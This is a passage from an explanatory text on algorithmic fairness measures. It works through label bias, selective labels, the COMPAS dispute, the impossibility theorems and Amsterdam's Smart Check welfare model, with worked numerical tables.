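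Yeom and Tschantz, in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2021), connect each assumption to a measure. They require that the gap in decisions be no larger than the real gap between the groups. If the recorded gap is real, Equalized Odds guarantees this, because TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1. If the groups are really equal, any gap in selection rates is too large, so only Demographic Parity meets the requirement. Predictive Parity gives no guarantee under either assumption. For example, the very strict lender, who approved 6 repayers and 1 defaulter in group 2, had equal precision in both groups, but the gap between the groups was 30 points in repayment and 49 points in approvals.

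Many real cases probably lie between the two assumptions. Suppose that 20 points of the recorded 30-point gap came from biased records and the other 10 were real. The original lender's 18-point gap in approvals would then exceed the real gap, even though its recorded error rates are equal. A lender with equal selection rates would ignore the real 10-point gap. Choosing between the measures requires evidence about how the records were made, which can't be calculated from the records.

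### When the label stands for something else

The best-documented case of a label that measured the wrong thing comes from a health-care algorithm. US health systems use such algorithms to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrollment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

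The tool was meant to find people with great medical needs, but its developers trained it to predict the cost of their care. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Black patients in the sample had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year).

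Obermeyer and colleagues then tested sufficiency by comparing patients with the same score, and the result depended on which outcome they used as Y. With cost as Y, the score passed fairly well, as Black and white patients with equal scores went on to cost similar amounts. With illness as Y, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

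In this case, an auditor who distrusted the label would have done worse by switching to Demographic Parity. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 18% of the people in the program, so the hospital was already enrolling them at roughly 1.6 times the rate of white patients. A selection-rate audit would have missed the disadvantage to Black patients, which only a better measure of need revealed. Enforcing equal rates would have cut their share of places to about 12%.

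Demographic Parity also does not remove the label's influence on the decision. An auditor can test it without Y, but the hospital would still have ranked patients within each race by predicted cost and offered places to the most expensive, who are not always the sickest.

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue from this case that an audit can certify an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen its target. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, which alternatives those people considered, and why any proxy represents the real goal. Hardt and colleagues made a milder version of this point in 2016, when they called for "domain-specific scrutiny" in defining the target.

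*Classification* replies that a bad target is a problem for all supervised learning, since the model learns from the same labels that the auditor uses. The textbook suggests that if people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to stop using supervised learning for that decision. This is a fair defence of Equalized Odds against its rivals, but it does not make the audit informative. An auditor who uses the developer's labels will tend to share the developer's mistake.

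### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the selective-labels problem, the labels are accurate but missing for many people. A lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approves, so it can calculate its precision but not its TPR. In group 1, 48 of the approved applicants repaid, and the lender refused 44 others. If all 44 would have defaulted, the TPR is 1. If all 44 would have repaid, it is 48/92, or 0.52. In group 2, with 24 known repayers and 62 refusals, the TPR is between 0.28 and 1. Group 1's TPR could therefore be anywhere from 0.48 below group 2's to 0.72 above it. The selection rates, 0.56 and 0.38, don't depend on what the refused applicants would have done.

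The lender could narrow the range by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. Small trials are unreliable, however. Six of the 62 people refused in group 2 would have repaid. If the lender approved ten of the 62 at random, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the sample included none of those six, and the lender would then estimate that it had missed no repayers. A larger trial is more reliable, but it requires more loans that the lender expects to lose money on, and it can also harm more borrowers if default damages their credit.

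The lender could also estimate the missing outcomes from the applicants' scores. This costs nothing, but it assumes that the scores are accurate for people unlike those the lender has approved before. If the scores underestimate how likely group 2 applicants are to repay, the lender would also underestimate how many of those it rejected would have repaid, and the audit would make the lender look fairer than it is.

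### Decisions that change the outcome

All the error-based measures assume that the decision does not affect Y. *Classification* points out that this is often false. A school may predict which students will drop out so that teachers can help them stay. If the help works, the prediction looks like an error.

Suppose a model flags 40 students in each of two groups, and in each group 30 of the 40 would drop out without help. Tutoring keeps 15 of the 30 in school in the first group and 6 in the second. So 15 of the 40 flagged students drop out in the first group and 24 in the second, and the precision calculated from these recorded outcomes is 0.38 for the first group and 0.60 for the second. An auditor might report that the model works worse for the first group, when the model was equally good for both and the tutoring worked better for the first. Selection rates are again unaffected, and would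 be the same if the tutoring had helped no one, so Demographic Parity cannot show whether the program worked.

### Arrests and offences

In criminal justice, the label usually records an arrest, though the outcome that matters is an offence. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) note in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that police tend to concentrate on poorer neighborhoods, which biases US crime data against Black people. How much this bias distorts a fairness audit depends on the measure used.

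Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 40 people in each group commit another offence. In both groups, a model flags 20 of the 40 who reoffend and 12 of the 60 who do not. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 40% in the other. These rates are the same for flagged and unflagged reoffenders, and the auditor sees only the arrests.

| | True figure, both groups | Heavily policed group, from arrests | Lightly policed group, from arrests |
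|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection rate** | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| **TPR** | 20/40 = 0.50 | 16/32 = 0.50 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| **FPR** | 12/60 = 0.20 | 16/68 = 0.24 | 24/84 = 0.29 |
| **Precision** | 20/32 = 0.63 | 16/32 = 0.50 | 8/32 = 0.25 |
| **False omission rate** | 20/68 = 0.29 | 16/68 = 0.24 | 8/68 = 0.12 |

The model treats the groups identically by every measure, but precision calculated from arrest records differs greatly between them. An auditor who trusted those records would conclude that the model flags people in the lightly policed group on weak evidence. A developer who then equalized precision would flag fewer people in that group or more people in the heavily policed group.

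Reoffenders whom police missed do not bias Equal Opportunity if the recorded reoffenders are a random sample of all reoffenders. The TPR is a share of the recorded reoffenders, so under that condition it is right on average, however small the sample. The missed reoffenders are counted as negatives, which distorts the FPR and both predictive rates.

This protection disappears if the model's scores and the police's arrests depend on the same factors. Suppose officers in the lightly policed group patrol only a few streets, and the model gives people on those streets high scores. Of the 16 reoffenders they arrest, the model might have flagged 14. The measured TPR would be 14/16, or 0.88, even though the true TPR is still 0.50.

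### When a constraint can repair biased labels

Blum and Stangl proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) that requiring equal TPRs can help a model learn the right rule from biased data. They considered several ways training data can be biased against a disadvantaged group, including wrongly negative labels and missing positive examples. Under a range of such conditions, a model trained for accuracy on the biased data, subject to Equal Opportunity, recovers the classifier that would be most accurate on unbiased data.

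In a hypothetical loan portfolio, two groups each have 50 applicants with strong applications and 50 with weak ones. In each group, 40 of the strong applicants and 10 of the weak ones actually repay. But half of group 2's repayers, chosen at random, are wrongly recorded as defaulters.

| | Strong applicants recorded as repaying | Weak applicants recorded as repaying |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
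| **Group 2** | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

The best rule is to approve the strong applicants in both groups, which leads to 20 mistakes in each. A lender that trusts the records will approve group 1's strong applicants but refuse everyone in group 2, because even its strong applicants seem more likely to default than repay. According to the records, refusing all of group 2 leads to 25 mistakes, while approving its strong applicants leads to 35. Refusing all of group 2 actually leads to 50 mistakes.

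Now suppose the lender also has to equalize TPRs. Approving only the strong applicants gives a TPR of 0.80 in both groups, 40/50 in group 1 and, on the biased records, 20/25 in group 2. This policy makes 55 recorded mistakes. Refusing everyone would also equalize the TPRs, but it would make 75. The lender therefore approves the strong applicants in both groups, which is the rule it would have chosen with correct records.

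The repair works only because the most accurate rule already has equal TPRs. If group 2 really had 25 strong applicants and 75 weak ones, with the same repayment rates for each type, a rule approving only the strong ones would accept 20 of the group's 35 repayers, a TPR of 0.57 against 0.80 in group 1. Satisfying Equal Opportunity would then require the lender to give up the most accurate rule.

Demographic Parity would also have led the lender to the best rule in the original version, because both groups have the same number of strong applicants and that rule selects half of each group. Predictive Parity would have done harm, because on the biased records, precision among group 2's strong applicants is only 0.40, and no other choice of applicants in that group gives higher precision. To match it, the lender would have to approve two weak applicants for every strong one in group 1, or approve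 nobody in one of the groups.

Another possible repair is to change the data until the groups have the same base rate. Narla, Sariola and colleagues (2026) found that resampling hiring data this way seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured the result against data from audit studies.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Ceccon and colleagues tested how biased labels affect models. In seven datasets, they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, then trained standard models on the altered data without any fairness constraint. They measured the gaps between groups on test data with the original labels, and repeated each experiment ten times.

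The table gives their results for logistic regression on the five datasets that are not medical images, one of which they used twice. Each gap is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The three figures are for no labels flipped, 20% flipped and all flipped.

| Prediction | Groups | TPR gap | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | men / women | 0.08 → 0.21 → 0.55 | 0.18 → 0.20 → 0.25 |
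| High income | married / unmarried | 0.36 → 0.43 → 0.63 | 0.37 → 0.38 → 0.40 |
| No reoffence (COMPAS) | white / Black | 0.17 → 0.21 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.28 → 0.12 |
| Low violent crime | white / other | 0.33 → 0.39 → 0.67 | 0.62 → 0.63 → 0.70 |
| Employment | white / other | 0.05 → 0.05 → 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Good credit | over 25 / younger | 0.07 → 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.06 → 0.11 → 0.27 |

With 20% of labels flipped, only the two income rows show increases clearly larger than the variation between runs. For a neural network that read chest X-rays, the TPR gap between men and women also rose, from 0.01 to 0.09 with 20% of labels flipped and to 0.48 with all flipped.

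The TPR gap between men and women in the income data grew by 47 points, while the selection gap grew by only 7. The selection-rate formula explains most of this difference. The model's TPR for women fell from 0.53 to 0.05, but only 11% of the women in the data had a high income, so the fall lowered the women's selection rate by about 5 points. In the credit data, 58% of the younger applicants were good risks, and the two gaps grew by similar amounts. An auditor who watches only selection rates can therefore miss severe harm to qualified people when they are a small part of their group.

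Ceccon and colleagues compared biased labels with another commonly suspected cause of unfairness, too little data on the disadvantaged group. Removing every woman from the income training data raised the TPR gap from 0.08 to 0.21, the same increase as flipping a fifth of the high-earning women's labels. On most of the other datasets, leaving out the disadvantaged group changed the gap little. They suggest that if labels are even slightly biased, it may be better to leave the group out. In six of eight comparisons with 20% of labels flipped, the gap was smaller without the group, but the difference was well outside the variation between runs only for married and unmarried people.

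In the COMPAS results, the TPR gap and the selection gap were both smaller with every positive label for Black defendants flipped than with none flipped, even though the model's TPR fell sharply for both races. It fell from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants. The other features in these data predict race only weakly, so the false labels for Black defendants also affected the model's predictions for white defendants. A second type of model, a support vector classifier, predicted that every defendant would reoffend, which made both gaps exactly zero.

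## Which measures can hold at the same time

In 2016, ProPublica found that the error rates of the COMPAS tool differed by race. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that the tool's predictions were equally reliable for Black and white defendants. They had judged the same scores by different error-based measures, and the dispute led researchers to ask whether any tool could have equalized both.

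### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported on the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more, on a scale of 1 to 10, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending (ProPublica, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). A false positive is therefore someone who scored 5 or more but was not arrested again within two years. Of the defendants, 6,150 were Black or white.

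| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| **Base rate** (reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| **Selection rate** (higher-risk score) | 59% | 35% |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **False negative rate** | 28% | 48% |
| **Precision** | 63% | 59% |
| **False omission rate** | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica criticized COMPAS because its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants and its false negative rate was higher for white defendants. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfies Predictive Parity, and ProPublica's own tables roughly support this, with precision of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

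Reoffending rates match less closely among defendants with low scores, at 35% for Black defendants and 29% for white defendants. With this many people, the six-point gap is too large to be chance, whereas the four-point gap in precision is borderline. At this cutoff, COMPAS comes closer to satisfying Predictive Parity than sufficiency.

Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low and suggested 7 instead. Chouldechova found that the error rates still differed substantially there.

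A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that the two-year dataset contains too many reoffenders, 45.1% across all races compared with 36.2% after a correction. The extra reoffenders can't affect the false positive rate, which counts only people who did not reoffend, and they hardly change the false negative rate if COMPAS scored them like other reoffenders. But they inflate precision, which the correction would lower from 61% to about 52% across all defendants if the error rates stayed the same.

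### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that precision and the error rates depend on each other through the base rate p. Among the people a classifier selects, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. The number of true positives is the TPR times the number of people with a positive outcome. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the number of people with a negative outcome gives the FPR:

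FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The first factor is the group's ratio of positive to negative outcomes, also called the base odds. For the original lender, the formula gives 60/40 × 8/48 × 0.80 = 0.20 in group 1 and 30/70 × 14/24 × 0.80 = 0.20 in group 2.

If two groups have the same precision and TPR, the second and third factors are the same for both, so their FPRs must be proportional to their base odds. Unless the FPR is zero, all three rates can match only if the base rates do too.

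In Broward County, the base odds were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. A tool with equal precision and equal TPRs for both groups would have given Black defendants an FPR 1.63 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, because the higher TPR for Black defendants multiplied the 1.63 by 1.38 and the tool's slightly higher precision for them multiplied it by 0.85. Given equal precision, the difference in base rates made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable, but it did not determine the exact gaps that ProPublica reported.

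*FACT* (2020) states the exceptions to this result. A classifier can have equal precision, equal FPRs and equal false negative rates across groups if the base rates are equal, if it has no false positives, or if it has no true positives. An imperfect classifier can meet the second condition. Suppose the lender approves 48 repayers in group 1, 24 repayers in group 2 and no defaulters in either group. Precision is 1, the TPR is 0.80 and the FPR is 0 in both groups, even though the lender refuses 18 people who would have repaid. These decisions satisfy Equalized Odds and Predictive Parity, but not sufficiency, because the false omission rate is 12/52 (0.23) in group 1 and 6/76 (0.08) in group 2.

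A tool like COMPAS makes both kinds of error, so at least one rate has to differ between the two groups. Chouldechova lists three ways to choose which. The table shows the result of each choice for Black defendants, calculated from the identity with the figures for white defendants unchanged.

| | FPR | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White defendants, actual** | 23% | 48% | 59% |
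| **Black defendants, actual** | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| **Black defendants, equal precision and FPR** | 23% | 68% | 59% |
| **Black defendants, equal precision and false negative rate** | 38% | 48% | 59% |
| **Black defendants, equal error rates** | 23% | 48% | 70% |

Equalizing precision and the FPR would mean missing about two-thirds of Black reoffenders, which Chouldechova calls a substantial drop in accuracy. She thinks it may sometimes be better to equalize the error rates and let precision differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each race. The identity shows only which combinations are arithmetically consistent. How well COMPAS scores separate reoffenders from others in each group determines which of those combinations are achievable with the scores.

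### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no decisions at a single cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves. They combine calibration within groups with two further conditions:

- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in each group.
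- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal error rates but are weaker than separation because they compare only averages. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three conditions can hold at the same time only if the base rates are equal or the available information allows perfect prediction.

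This is because calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Suppose repayers have an average score of 0.80 in both groups of the loan example. In group 1, repayers make up 60% of applicants and contribute 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 to the group average of 0.60. Defaulters contribute the other 0.12, so their average score is 0.12/0.40 = 0.30. In group 2, repayers contribute 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 to the group average of 0.30. Defaulters contribute the other 0.06, so their average score is 0.06/0.70, or about 0.09. Defaulters in group 1 therefore have a much higher average score than those in group 2.

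In general, if repayers average x, defaulters must average

p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

If the base rates differ, this can be the same in both groups only if x = 1, in which case every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem holds however the scores are computed, so it also applies to a judge who writes down a probability for each defendant. They don't recommend which condition to give up, but they say it is "clearly crucial" for a risk tool to satisfy calibration, and that it may still be important to know that the tool violates the other two.

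### Pair by pair

These theorems rule out only particular combinations under particular conditions, so a lender may still be able to satisfy more than one measure at a time. Suppose the lender keeps its decisions for group 1, where it approves 48 of 60 repayers and 8 of 40 defaulters. The table shows what it would have to do in group 2 to satisfy various pairs of measures.

| Pair | Repayers approved in group 2 | Defaulters approved in group 2 | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | Precision |
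|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal Opportunity and Predictive Parity** | 24 of 30 | 4 of 70 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| **Equal Opportunity and Demographic Parity** | 24 of 30 | 32 of 70 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| **Demographic Parity and Predictive Parity** | 48 needed, only 30 exist | 8 of 70 | 0.56 | impossible | 0.11 | 0.86 |

**Equal Opportunity and Predictive Parity** can both hold even when the lender makes mistakes and the base rates are far apart. The original lender could satisfy both by refusing 10 of the 14 defaulters it approves in group 2 without losing any repayers, which would probably require better information about that group's applicants. It could also adopt the laxer policy for group 1, which makes 20 more loans to defaulters there. Either way, the ratio of the groups' FPRs equals the ratio of their base odds, so a defaulter in group 1 is 3.5 times as likely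 to get a loan as one in group 2.

**Equal Opportunity and Demographic Parity** are also compatible here, but all 18 of the additional loans in group 2 go to people who default. Equalized Odds also requires equal false positive rates. When both error rates are equal across groups, the gap in selection rates is (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates. Demographic Parity can then hold only if the base rates are equal or the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as a lottery does.

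**Demographic Parity and Predictive Parity** do not both hold in this example because the lender would need 48 repayers among 56 approvals in group 2, which has only 30 repayers. Both measures can hold only if selection rate × precision is no higher than either group's base rate. If group 2 had 50 repayers, the lender could approve 48 of them and 8 defaulters. With the original base rates, the lender could satisfy both measures by lending less to group 1. Approving 24 repayers and 4 defaulters in each group gives a selection rate of 0.28 and a precision of 0.86 in both, but the TPR would then be 0.40 in group 1 and 0.80 in group 2.

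**Demographic Parity and sufficiency** cannot both hold when base rates differ, whatever the classifier's accuracy. By the base-rate equation used earlier for Predictive Parity, a group's selection rate, precision and false omission rate determine its base rate. Demographic Parity requires equal selection rates across groups, and sufficiency requires equal precision and false omission rates, so the base rates must be equal too. With group 1's figures, the equation gives 0.56 × 48/56 + 0.44 × 12/44 = 0.60. Any group with the same three rates must therefore have 60 repayers per 100 applicants, but group 2 has 30.

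In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that a score can satisfy sufficiency and have the same distribution in both groups only if the groups' base rates are equal. Under sufficiency, applicants with the same score have the same repayment rate, whatever their group. If the groups also have the same distribution of scores, their average repayment rates, which are their base rates, must be equal. This holds even for a score that predicts repayment perfectly.

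**Equalized odds and sufficiency** can both hold under unequal base rates only if the classifier is right about everyone or wrong about everyone. A lender that approved every defaulter and no repayers would satisfy both measures, with a precision of 0 and a false omission rate of 1 in both groups.

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove a more general result. If two groups differ at all in their recorded features, then for any finite list of criteria that compare averages between the groups, there is another such criterion on which they differ, even if their base rates are equal. This doesn't necessarily undermine fairness audits, because the extra criterion can be the average of almost any function of the data. For loan applicants, it might be a combination of age and years at the current address that nobody has a reason to equalize. A model that meets every criterion on a checklist may still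 treat the groups differently in some respect, but the theorem doesn't show that this difference matters.

### When there are more than two outcomes

Two of these conflicts weaken when the outcome has more than two values. Grazioso and colleagues prove that independence and separation can then both hold under strict conditions. Suppose half of the students in each of two groups graduate. In the first group, 30% drop out and 20% are still enrolled, and in the second these figures are reversed. A classifier might predict graduation reasonably well but be unable to tell dropouts from students who are still enrolled. It can then select the same share of each group and have the same error rates for each outcome in both groups, because the groups' outcomes differ only in the split between dropouts and enrolled students.

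Separation and sufficiency can also hold at the same time. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Benger and Ligett, 2025) gives an example equivalent to three coin tosses. One group tosses fair coins, and the other tosses coins that land heads a quarter of the time. The outcome is the exact sequence of heads and tails, and the prediction is the number of heads. Separation holds because the sequence determines the number of heads, whatever the group. Sufficiency holds because, in both groups, all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely. The prediction doesn't fully determine the outcome, since a single head could have come on any of the three tosses. But it captures everything about the outcome that is related to group, which few real classifiers could do.

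### The same conflict in the 1970s

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that researchers in educational and employment testing had worked out much of this by 1976. In the late 1960s, T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if it consistently predicted too high or too low a result for members of a group, an idea close to sufficiency. Robert Thorndike proposed instead that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. In the loan example, this ratio is 56/60 (0.93) for group 1 and 38/30 (1.27) for group 2. In 1971, Richard Darlington restated both criteria as correlations and proved them incompatible unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later. Nancy Cole proposed equal TPRs in 1973, Robert Linn described equal precision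 that same year, and Petersen and Novick considered the equivalents of Equalized Odds and sufficiency in 1976.

Research on such definitions then largely stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the competing definitions, which made it unclear when to prefer one over another. Several of the researchers had already concluded that statistics could not settle the choice. Linn wrote in 1976 that the models contained implicit values that people needed to deal with explicitly. Cole later called the overall results "ultimately disappointing".

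### How close a compromise can come

The theorems concern exact equality, which auditors seldom require. Chouldechova calculated which error rates are possible for Black defendants if their precision may differ from the 59% for white defendants by up to 5, 10 or 12.5 percentage points. She found that even a small tolerance allows a wide range of error rates. But matching both of the error rates for white defendants takes a precision gap of about 11 points, which only the 12.5-point tolerance allows.

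*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) extends this idea by allowing a small gap in every rate. If the base rates are 0.50 and 0.40, a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups would have a precision of 0.80 in the first group and 0.73 in the second. Changing the second group's TPR to 0.82 and its FPR to 0.17 would raise its precision to 0.76, and no rate would then differ between the groups by more than four percentage points. With base rates of 0.60 and 0.30, as in the loan example, the lender's predictions would have to be much more accurate to keep the gaps this small.

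Since base rates are known before anyone trains a model, a practitioner can check in advance whether a given tolerance is arithmetically possible. A model with the right rates must still be found, and Bell and colleagues report finding many in experiments on five real datasets. They also found that compromises were often easier when the decision-maker could select only a few people. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a program selects 2% of each group and 40% of each group qualifies, the TPR cannot exceed 5% in either group, so the TPRs can't differ by more than five points, even if qualified members of one group are several times as likely to be selected as those in the other.

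Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that a score can nearly satisfy all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. In *Beyond Impossibility*, Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this result for ordinary classification rates. If a classifier comes close to both separation and sufficiency and the base rates differ substantially, then the TPR, the true negative rate and the accuracy of both positive and negative predictions must either all be close to 1 in every group or all be close to 0.

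Gultchin and colleagues find this encouraging because a fairly accurate classifier can keep both kinds of violation small. That offers little help where prediction is hard. COMPAS was right about only 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants in ProPublica's data. For such tools, their more useful suggestion is to compare models with similar accuracy and calibration to find the one with the smallest gaps in error rates. COMPAS's gaps could be larger than necessary, even though they can't be eliminated entirely.

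They also propose a way to train such models. At each step, the training procedure measures the largest violations of separation and of sufficiency, and penalizes whichever is worse. This stops a model from doing well on one criterion by doing very badly on the other. They tested the method on COMPAS, census income, education and colored-digit data, and report better trade-offs than existing methods.

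Benger and Ligett measure the trade-off using mutual information, which is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the variables are independent, so each of the three basic conditions has a violation measured in bits. A step in one of their proofs implies an exact relationship:

sufficiency violation + Demographic Parity violation = Equalized Odds violation + base-rate difference

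The last term is the mutual information between group and outcome. For the original lender, assuming equally large groups, the equation is 0.043 + 0.024 = 0 + 0.067. However the lender decides, the two violations on the left add up to at least 0.067 bits for these applicants. The whole amount is a violation of Demographic Parity if the lender predicts every outcome correctly, and of sufficiency if it approves applicants by lottery.

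Benger and Ligett also trace the smallest possible sufficiency violation for each level of separation violation. If group membership adds no information about repayment beyond the lender's other data, this curve never rises and is convex, so relaxing separation helps most at the start. They suggest that a small relaxation of calibration can likewise bring a relatively large improvement in error rates. Convexity alone does not guarantee this, since a straight line is also convex, and the curves they show come from simulations.

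Removing information about group from a lender's data can make sufficiency impossible to satisfy. Benger and Ligett prove that no rule based on the data can satisfy sufficiency if the data reveal less about an applicant's group than repayment does. The earlier example, in which two groups have identical features but repayment rates of 80% and 60%, meets this condition.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

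Amsterdam had to choose between these measures when it built Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications staff should investigate. The model used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded sex or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organization, describes the project in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse wrote tests that city officials ran on the confidential data.

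An investigation can involve home visits and demands for bank statements, so the city focused on people whom the model wrongly flagged. It chose to equalize the *false positive share*, the number of false positives divided by the number of people in the group. The city rejected equal false discovery rates, which are equivalent to equal precision, because it thought they focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. Lighthouse gives these figures for the original model, and the base rates and precision can be calculated from them.

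| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** (worth investigating) | 47% | 60% |
| **Selection rate** (flagged) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **False positive share** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **False positive rate** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Precision** | 60.4% | 66.7% |

As in COMPAS, the group with the higher base rate has a much higher FPR and slightly higher precision. The base rates come from the city's labels, which relied on past investigations and on caseworkers' subjective judgments, so they may partly reflect earlier bias.

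The false positive share equals the FPR multiplied by 1 minus the base rate, so equalizing one doesn't equalize the other when base rates differ. If the city had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the same share of each group would have been wrongly flagged. But among applicants who did not need investigating, non-Dutch applicants would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

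The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among the rest. The retrained model had nearly equal false positive shares for the two nationality groups.

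The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, however, and so did the difference in FPR between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse writes that such a trade-off is mathematically guaranteed, and that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. This is too strong, because the theorems show that certain gaps cannot all be zero, not that narrowing one must widen another. Suppose a lender approves 24 repayers and 42 defaulters in group 2, then learns to refuse 14 of those defaulters, and leaves group 1 as before. The gap in FPR falls from 0.40 to 0.20, the gap in precision from 0.49 to 0.40 and the gap in selection rates from 0.10 to 0.04. A trade-off was more likely in Amsterdam because precision was already higher for non-Dutch applicants, and removing false positives from that group tends to raise it further.

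From June to August 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on all incoming applications. (The tool's official Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, dates the pilot from April to July.) Most of the disparities reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, though it was meant to reduce them, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city shelved the project. Lighthouse Reports dates this to November 2023 in its methodology and to the fall of 2024 in *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

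Lighthouse suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the applications in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they normally handled. This could explain the extra investigations, but not why the disparities reversed. The impossibility theorems don't explain the reversal either, because they describe conflicts between measures in a single population. In Amsterdam, the one measure the city had chosen to equalize was nearly equal on past applications and unequal on new ones.

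## Whether unequal error rates show unfair treatment

In choosing its measure, Amsterdam assumed that a model treats a group unfairly when it wrongly flags more of that group's members. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians disagree about this. To see why, imagine a judge who decides which defendants to detain before trial, and an auditor who somehow knows which of them would reoffend if released.

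| | Would reoffend: detained / released | Would not reoffend: detained / released | Selection rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **Group 2** | 16 / 16 | 4 / 64 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Selection now means detention, which is a burden, so the false positive rate matters most to the defendants. Among people who would not reoffend, the judge detains one in five from group 1 and about one in seventeen from group 2.

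### The argument for equal error rates

The case for saying that the judge wrongs group 1 has four premises:

1. People with the same outcome have the same claim. Someone who would not reoffend has a claim to be released, whatever their group.
2. Mistakes impose costs on the people who suffer them.
3. No group should bear more of these costs than another.
4. A group's error rate measures how much of the cost its members bear.

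Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, say the general aim of research on algorithmic fairness is that a system's errors should not systematically disadvantage one group, which is close to the ban on unequal burdens. Supporters of equal error rates pay less attention to the premise about measurement, which is the one critics mostly attack.

Hardt and colleagues add an argument about who should bear the burden of uncertainty. They observe that when prediction is uncertain, the best score can be more closely related to group than the outcome is. In the example, 50% of group 1 and 32% of group 2 would reoffend, a gap of 18 points, but the gap in detention is 30 points. Members of group 1 then bear the burden of the judge's uncertainty. Under Equalized Odds, the gap in detention could not exceed 18 points.

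They describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker, and think it reasonable because a lender can invest in better predictions and an applicant can't. Without a constraint, a lender may decide that predicting well for a small group isn't worth the trouble. The argument is strongest when the decision-maker bears the loss, as in the credit-score study, where Equalized Odds cost the lender a fifth of its profit. A judge has no profit to lose, so any harm from the constraint would fall mostly on other people.

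### Hellman's defence of error ratios

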